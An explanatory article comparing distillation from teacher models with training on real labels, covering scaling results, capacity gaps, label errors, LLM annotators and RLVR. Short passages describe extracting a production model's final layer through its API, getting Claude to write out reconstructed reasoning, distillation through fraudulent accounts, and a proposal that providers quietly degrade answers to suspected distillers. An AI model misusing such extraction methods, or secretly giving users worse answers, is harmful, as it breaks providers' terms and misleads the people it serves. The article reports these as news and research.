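Distillation clearly works better when the teacher and its stored outputs already exist. If the developer has to run the teacher, the two methods perform equally well within the formula's margin of error, but a smaller teacher would change that. A 3B model trained on a trillion tokens would have about the same loss as the 7B model and take less than half as much compute to run. Distillation would then use 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in total and reach a loss of 2.28, while training on real text with the same compute would reach only 2.31. Busbridge and colleagues therefore recommend small teachers with very long training when someone else has already done that training. If the developer has to train the teacher but can store its logits, the best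 teacher has the usual balance of size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

They conclude that distillation is more efficient than training on real text only if both of these conditions hold:

- The student's tokens or compute stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size.
- The teacher already exists, or will be useful for more than training one student.

If a developer would be training a teacher for only one student, skipping the teacher and spending the entire compute budget on training the student on real text gives a model at least as good.

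Sharing the teacher among several students helps, but in this example it would take many. The 1B model would need about 56B tokens of real text, or 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, to reach 2.28. Distillation with stored logits saves about 2.2 × 10²⁰ of those operations, so the 7B teacher would have to train nearly thirty such students to offset the compute the teacher required, or far fewer if it also serves customers.

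The comparison also assumes that the developer can get a trillion tokens of fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied what happens when the developer can only repeat or paraphrase existing text. Their fit for repetition implies that, for a 1B-parameter model, repeating 20B fresh tokens could never be worth more than training on about 85B fresh tokens. This is a slight extrapolation, as their largest model had 600 million parameters.

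Distillation can also use spare compute to get more from a fixed collection of text, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Qin and colleagues report that one student in that paper kept most of the improvement that an ensemble had gained from the same text. Training a teacher for a single student may therefore be worthwhile when text is scarcer than compute, a case that Busbridge and colleagues' second condition doesn't cover.

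### The capacity gap

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point the student gets worse, and researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues' coefficients show it clearly for a 198M student trained on 128B tokens, which would have a loss of 2.48 on real text:

| Teacher's loss | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
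| Student's loss | 2.53 | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.48 |

The best teacher for this student has a loss of 2.2. A teacher with a loss of 1.9 is hardly better than no teacher. The formula predicts about that loss for a 12.6B model trained on 512B tokens.

The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size. A 2.4B model trained on 48B tokens and a 1.5B model trained on 87B tokens both have a predicted loss of 2.2, so they should produce equally good students. Busbridge and colleagues tested this by varying the teacher's size and training separately, with the student fixed. The student's loss changed smoothly with the teacher's loss, and adding the teacher's size did not improve the prediction. The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, so it makes sense that the teacher's size matters only by affecting their quality.

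Busbridge and colleagues also prove that a capacity gap can arise in a much simpler setting. Suppose the correct function is a sum of four features, each with a weight of 1, and the square root of the sum of a model's squared weights cannot exceed 1.5. A teacher that can use only two features gives each a weight of 1, and a student limited to the same two features copies it exactly. A teacher that can use all four must reduce every weight to 0.75 to stay within the limit. Its error is 0.5, compared with the two-feature teacher's 1.41, but it is less accurate on the two features the student can use. The student copies those reduced weights, and its error rises from 1.41 to 1.46.

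They found the same pattern when small neural networks learned an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. Students eventually got worse as the teacher got wider, or as a teacher of fixed width got more training data. Nobody has shown that large language models have a capacity gap for this reason, but the measurements are consistent with that explanation, since the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

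### Is the teacher's loss really all that matters?

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, partly confirm this. They trained a 1.7B student on 50B tokens with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7B to 8B parameters and were trained on 10B to 300B tokens. The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on unseen text from the student's training source, regardless of the teacher's size, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. But it predicted improvement poorly on other kinds of text and on 15 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the student's relative improvement in benchmark accuracy over training on real text alone.

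| Teacher's training tokens | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 80B | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 300B | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The 8B teacher with the most training had the lowest loss, but it helped the student less than a 1.7B teacher with the same training. But the differences are small. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% are about 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the best mix of teacher and real text separately for each teacher and type of test, which makes every gain look somewhat larger.

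Busbridge and colleagues reported that benchmark results closely follow the loss, but their models scored close to chance on the harder ones, so they could not have detected much difference there. The teacher's loss therefore seems a good way to choose a teacher if the aim is a low loss on similar text, but less reliable for other aims. Lu and Liu also generally got better students by keeping some weight on real text, especially with weak teachers, whereas mixing made little difference for Busbridge and colleagues.

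The capacity gap also appears in on-policy distillation after pretraining. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained students on mathematics problems with teachers of 0.5B to 14B parameters. Their 0.5B student reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3B teacher, 39.0% with a 7B and 37.7% with a 14B. In general, larger teachers helped only up to about the student's own size.

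Bao and colleagues also estimate that, of two teachers with the same test score, the smaller one produces the better student. The evidence for this is thin, because larger teachers almost always scored higher in the main experiments, and only a few additional runs separate the effect of size from that of score.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap also exists when students learn from a teacher's written reasoning, but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in practice.

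### Instructions and responses

Fine-tuning a pretrained model to follow instructions requires suitable responses, which are much scarcer than ordinary text. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, compared the two methods on Tulu 3, a collection of 939,000 instructions with responses. They treated the responses as ground truth, although models wrote many of them. The teacher was a 70B Llama model fine-tuned on the same examples as the students. During distillation, the students trained on both the dataset's responses and their own, with the teacher's probabilities as targets.

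The table gives the gain from distillation over fine-tuning, in points averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training examples | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B student | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3B student | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8B student | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The paper's text reports a gain of up to 5 points with 10,000 examples, but the average gains in its detailed results are no higher than 2.4. Even these may overstate the benefit of distillation, because each distilled student was the fine-tuned model with further training. On the full dataset, the 8B student scored 51.52 after distillation and 51.57 after fine-tuning alone.

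One benchmark, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, accounts for much of the decline. Without BBH, the 8B student's gain from distillation falls more gradually, from 1.7 points at 10,000 examples to 0.8 at 80,000 and 0.1 on the full set, where the 3B student still gains 0.9 points. The evidence that distillation stops helping is therefore stronger for the largest student than for the smaller ones. Distillation also lowered the average score of a 7B Qwen model from 51.16 to 49.16, but BBH accounted for the entire drop.

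Liu and colleagues suspected that the teacher had little to add because it had learned from the same examples as the student. They replaced it with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was trained on much broader data and with human feedback. The 8B student then gained about 4 points on the full dataset. This supports their explanation, but the two teachers differed in several ways, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

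Both studies found that a teacher helps most when the student has little data, that the benefit fades as the data grows, and that a better teacher can prolong it. Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students benefit for longer, but in Liu and colleagues' study the smallest student had the most lasting gain. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that Liu and colleagues' students had already been pretrained, and the larger ones needed fewer examples to learn to follow instructions.

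Liu and colleagues also leave out the computation used by the teacher. By the 2*N* rule, fine-tuning an 8B model takes 48 billion operations per token and running a 70B teacher adds 140 billion, so distillation takes nearly four times as much computation, not counting any text the student generates. The extra computation hardly matters with 10,000 examples, when the main constraint is the number of examples, but on the full dataset it brings no improvement for the 8B student.

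A developer could also use the extra compute to train a larger student. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) makes this comparison for students that learn from a teacher's written-out reasoning, which is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary response and so takes more compute to train on. Reasoning distillation consistently helped on open-ended tasks but not on multiple-choice questions. Where it helped, using reasoning for only 25% to 50% of the training data gave most of the benefit.

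### Synthetic labels first, then human ones

When a task has only about a thousand human-labelled examples, the teacher can produce more training data. Liu and colleagues tested this on translation between Assamese and English, dialogue summaries, and school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. For each task, a 70B model wrote 100,000 new inputs, modelled on ten real examples at a time. A 70B teacher, fine-tuned on the human-labelled examples, then answered the new inputs.

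Liu and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers to the synthetic inputs, with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and then used distillation on the human-labelled examples. They compared this with fine-tuning on the human-labelled data, distillation on the same data, and distillation on a mixture of human-labelled and synthetic data.

| Task and student | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Mixture | Two stages |
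|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1B | 68.0 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Translation, 3B | 78.9 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Translation, 8B | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Summaries, 1B | 37.0 | 38.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| Summaries, 3B | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| Summaries, 8B | 41.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Science questions, 1B | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Science questions, 3B | 64.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
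| Science questions, 8B | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

Science questions are scored by percentage correct, and the other tasks by standard measures of similarity to a human's answer. The two-stage recipe scored highest in every comparison, but the synthetic examples account for most of its advantage. On the science questions, they raised the 1B student from 38.1% to 70.2%, and training in two stages added only 0.1 points. The order of training made a clearer difference for summaries, where training in two stages scored 0.9 to 2.4 points higher than training on the mixture.

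Most of the benefit came from the first several thousand synthetic examples, and the gains levelled off well before 100,000. Liu and colleagues did not try ordinary fine-tuning on the human labels as the second stage, so a developer who already has the synthetic examples can't tell from these results whether the final round of distillation is worth the effort.

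## When is a stronger teacher, or a set of correct labels, available?

The comparisons so far assumed that the developer could get both a teacher and a set of labels. Many developers can get only one, and some have access to a teacher whose owner forbids them to distil from it.

### What can make a teacher stronger

The most obvious way for a teacher to be stronger than its student is to have more parameters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said it had distilled the model from Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training.

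An ensemble can also outperform its members. In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, one network correctly identified 58.9% of short stretches of audio, and averaging the predictions of ten networks of the same design raised this to 61.1%. A single student trained on those averages reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run.

A model can also teach itself if it uses more computation as the teacher than it will as the student. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) had a network play Go with a search that ran 1,600 simulations before each move, then trained the network to predict the moves the search preferred. Improving the network also improved the search, so the search remained stronger than the network alone. At the end of training, the network had a playing-strength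 rating of 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it.

A language model can get a similar effect by voting among its own answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 solutions to each training question from a model, kept those that reached the most common answer, and trained the model on them without using any correct labels. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy with a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% it had reached by voting before the training.

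Voting helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 independent answers is right 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time, and training on it would make the model worse. In practice, a model's answers tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

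Finally, the teacher can have information that the student will lack. In *Learning by Cheating*, Dian Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a simulated driver that received the true positions of all the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, then used it to teach a student that received only a camera image. The language-model version is context distillation, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their teacher received a long prompt of example conversations, and the student, a copy of the same model, learned to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

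Distilling from a teacher that has extra information works less well when the student can't infer that information from its own input. For example, if a teacher driving model brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student is trained to brake on a camera image that contains no sign of the pedestrian.

### Why the leading developers have to make their own teachers

A company with the best available model has no stronger outside model to copy. It can train a larger model than it plans to sell and use that as a teacher, or use one of the other methods above. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. This gives the company a better small model, but it still has to train the large one on other data.

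Which model is strongest depends on the task. A company whose model leads in mathematics may trail a rival in writing code, and could use the rival's model as a teacher for that task. Whether it is allowed to do so depends mostly on access and contracts.

### Getting at the teacher

Commercial providers that reveal any of the probabilities needed for logit matching may reveal only a few. OpenAI has offered probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for some models. Providers have a security reason to limit this kind of access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 each. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

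Providers may also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model can learn from such text, but it is a reconstruction and may leave out the false starts in the original reasoning.

A developer with full access can still run into mismatched tokenizers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different model families use different ones. Suppose the teacher splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the student splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". After one token, the two models are at different points in the word, and the teacher may have no probability for "unbeliev".

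*Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad et al., 2024) sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares the two lists. The comparison ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to, so a student's 0.9 for "cat" would match a teacher's 0.9 for "dog". The paper therefore combines this comparison with the ordinary loss on the text.

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, instead compare the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the same stretch of text. If the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "believable" 0.4, its probability for "unbelievable" is 0.20. A student that gives "unbeliev" 0.3 and then "able" 0.9 has a probability of 0.27, which training should lower. Training on teacher-written text avoids the problem because the student splits the text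 into its own tokens.

Contracts can also limit which teacher models a team may use. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, but made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data. The exception would not have covered a team training a general chatbot, but it would probably have covered one that had a chatbot label customer emails and trained its own email sorter on the result. A later OpenAI services agreement kept the ban but replaced the detail with a defined term, "Permitted Exception", so a customer has to look up what it currently covers.

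Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. The developer gets all of the model's output probabilities, and nobody can cut off access. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that allows distillation, and Meta had changed its Llama licence in 2024 to let developers train other models on Llama's output. However, the teacher can be no stronger than the best open model.

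### The 2026 dispute over American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell access to in China. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on evidence such as network addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

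*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. In September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

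The fullest American account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models in breach of the providers' terms, often through resellers that disguise where requests come from. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence of state direction.

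China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That is a fair point about the technique, but many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, while the American companies' terms forbid it.

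None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But a Moonshot employee had replied to the earlier accusation about Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the employee's joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that of K3. Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, so Fable 5 can't have been the basis of K3, but it could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning using Fable 5. Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

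The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after DeepSeek first released V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, which may explain part of the list, but the agencies don't say so.

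It is even less clear how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies infer that it is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are better evidence of effort than of effect. Even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, though a small amount of good fine-tuning data can have a large effect. One university team built 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and used them to train a 72B model from Alibaba, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

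An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Only the developers could settle this, by training the same model with and without the American models' output.

The legal position is also unsettled. AsiaOne reports that distillation isn't illegal. It also reports that American officials warned Chinese regulators at talks in July that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The experts Shen cites reply that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Breaking a provider's terms is still a breach of contract, and the provider can close the account regardless of copyright law.

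The dispute may also affect uninvolved customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the options include shallower reasoning, and the provider would not tell the account holder. The Next Web objects that anyone suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Developers who are distilling with permission therefore have a reason to check a sample of the teacher's output before training on it.

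### Where correct labels come from

Labels raise fewer legal problems, but their cost and reliability vary enormously with the task.

Correct labels are easiest to get when a verifier can check the answer. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comes with tests that a computer can run in seconds. But weak tests can pass incorrect code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu et al., 2023) used 80 times as many tests for the same problems, and the measured success rates of language models fell by up to 28.9%. It also found faults in about 11% of the reference solutions. A verifier can also provide the training signal directly, so nobody has to collect labelled answers first.

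For some tasks, the correct answer arrives later without anyone having to judge it, as when the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right. These labels take little work to collect, but the delay can be long, and some outcomes never appear. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies judges in New York City who decide which defendants to release before trial. Court records show whether a released defendant failed to appear, but nobody can know whether the jailed defendants, about a quarter of the total, would have appeared.

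A model trained on the released defendants might therefore be wrong about those who were jailed, since judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the records. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing judges. They had the model choose which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail, then compared the outcome with stricter judges' results. This method can only test jailing more defendants, not releasing more, because the outcome of releasing a jailed defendant remains unknown.

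Other tasks need experts to label the data, which is expensive. CUAD, a dataset by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), marks the important clauses in 510 commercial contracts totalling 9,283 pages. At least four people reviewed each page. The team valued the work at over $2 million, or around $150 for each of the 13,000 labels, assuming 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour for a lawyer's time. Law students did much of the reviewing, so this figure is closer to the cost of replacing the labels than to what anyone paid.

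Experts also make mistakes, even in serious matters. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave slides to 115 American pathologists and compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three specialists.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
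| Abnormal cells, not cancer (atypia) | 48% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |

Overall agreement was 75%. The three specialists had been unanimous on only 75% of their cases before discussing them, so the standard for judging the other pathologists was itself an opinion reached through discussion. A model trained on one pathologist's labels would learn to identify invasive cancer quite reliably but would hardly learn to identify atypia.

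In some tasks, people disagree because there is no single correct answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined this in classifying online comments as toxic. It estimated what each annotator would consistently answer, leaving out careless slips, and scored a classifier against those individual answers instead of the majority's. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so the developer has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

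Disagreement between labellers can be useful where it reflects real ambiguity. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs, then trained classifiers on the proportion of judgements each class received. These classifiers did better on new images than classifiers trained on single labels. The proportions are soft labels that come from people, much like the true class probabilities that Menon and colleagues' ideal teacher would supply. Collecting them took half a million judgements, which explains why most datasets don't have them.

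For some questions, almost nobody can judge which answer is correct. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) wrote GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions. Experts who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and over half an hour per question, and guessing would give 25%. Ordinary annotators would be little use as a source of labels here, and for harder questions there are no experts who can supply them either.

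### Errors in standard datasets

Labels that developers treat as correct often contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets. They trained a model on each dataset and flagged the examples where it predicted a different label with high confidence. Crowd workers then checked the flagged examples and confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

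| Test set | Contents | Labels in error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.5% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

The average over all ten was at least 3.3%. It is a minimum because nobody checked most of the examples that the model had not flagged.

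Harder datasets also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from a popular exam-style test of language models and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. Among the virology questions they examined, 57% did. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, conflicted with published research. The exam's own team later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% in a similar subset.

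The way developers build hard datasets probably contributes to this. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions where leading models' answers didn't match the answer key, which also happens when a model is right and the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models match 90% of the correct keys and 5% of the wrong ones. After removing every question where the models matched the key, a third of the remaining keys are wrong. The same thing can happen when a developer collects training examples by looking for cases that a current model gets wrong.

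### Can a language model do the labelling?

The main attraction of using a teacher model's labels is their low cost. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and crowd workers sort tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. Judged against labels from trained research assistants, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

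Models compare less well with expert annotators. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on specialist texts from finance, law and biomedicine. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer several times and take a vote, brought little improvement and sometimes made the labels worse. Reasoning models such as o3-mini were not significantly better in most settings. The models in use at the end of 2026 are much stronger, so error rates have probably fallen, but developers can't assume that more reasoning will fix poor labels.

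*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a model can replace human annotators in a particular case. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the people. Across ten datasets, the best models passed on some tasks and failed on others. Passing shows only that the model agrees with these annotators, so it can't reveal mistakes they all share.

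High accuracy can also hide a damaging pattern of errors. Suppose two newspapers publish the same number of articles, and 30% of the articles in each are negative. A model labels the first newspaper perfectly but misses a sixth of the negative articles in the second. It is 97.5% accurate overall, but its labels show a false difference between the newspapers, 30% negative against 25%. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even with the best models, errors in the labels led to wrong conclusions for about one in three hypotheses.

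Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* that models are poor at predicting how human annotators will split over an example. Models trained to reason with verifiable rewards did worse, although this training usually improves accuracy. This may be because the training teaches a model to settle on one answer.

Paying people doesn't guarantee human labels either. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study was small, and its task was easy to hand to a language model, but a developer who buys labels this way may be distilling from an unknown teacher when they meant to train on ground truth.

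## When answers can be checked, is it better to copy a teacher or to learn from the checker?

Some answers are easy to check even when good solutions are hard to write. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a verifier such as a set of code tests checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. RLVR still needs ground truth, but only final answers or tests, not worked solutions.

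In the best-known comparisons, small models learned more from a strong teacher than from a verifier, and with much less compute. But those teachers had learned from verifiers. By 2026, many developers were using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to build teachers and distillation to pass on what they had learned.

### Three ways to learn from one problem

Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The answer is £100, but a student model might add 20% of 80 and get £96.

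When a student model is fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions, the teacher writes something like "£80 is 80% of the price, so divide 80 by 0.8", and the student trains on every token. The student gets a complete method, but no feedback on its own mistaken habit of adding 20% to £80.

In RLVR, the student writes several attempts and the verifier compares each final number with 100. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then scores each attempt against the others:

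$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right attempts score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. That one score applies to every token in the attempt. If a wrong attempt began sensibly, its first line gets the same −0.58 as its mistake.

In on-policy distillation, the student also writes the attempt, but the teacher scores each token. The word "add" gets a low score because the teacher would rarely write it at that point.

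| | Teacher's solutions | RLVR | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A target for every token of the teacher's text | One mark for each attempt | A score for every token of the attempt |
| Needs | Text from a teacher | A verifier, and a student that sometimes succeeds | A teacher's probabilities, and a student that already writes passable answers |

A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information. It averages 0.81 bits per attempt if the student succeeds a quarter of the time, and only 0.08 at a 1% success rate. Thinking Machines estimate that the information from distillation grows with the number of tokens, and a reasoning model's answer can have thousands. Some of that information is only about the teacher's style, though, so the student doesn't necessarily get thousands of times as much useful feedback.

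### What the direct comparisons found

DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one copy of a 32B Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its much larger reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
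|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

AIME is an American school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond is a selection of the expert science questions described earlier. The distilled model did better on all four tests and came within 10 points of its teacher on each.

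The comparison leaves out how R1 acquired its ability. Reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME accuracy of a preliminary model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts by a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

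DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7B and a 16B model, but neither improved meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A different 7B model, Qwen2-Math, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 with this method, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so size alone doesn't determine whether RLVR works. Qwen2-Math specialises in mathematics, so it probably found correct solutions more often at the start of training.

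Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also gives costs. Its 8B student first trained on teacher-written answers, and Alibaba then tried two ways to improve it:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

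AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 6.8-point difference amounts to about two problems. The tenfold difference in compute is more convincing, although the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. Alibaba could spread that compute over six small models.

Reinforcement learning also did not change the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while on-policy distillation raised it. This suggests that training with the verifier mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve, and that learning from the teacher also helped it solve new ones.

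Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimate that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written solutions would have taken about 2 million in total. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes a ninth of the compute if the solutions already exist, and a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. Nobody ran the 2-million-solution version, so these ratios assume the earlier trend would have continued. The teacher was another 8B model, which worked slightly better than a 32B one, but the compute estimate assumes the 32B model.

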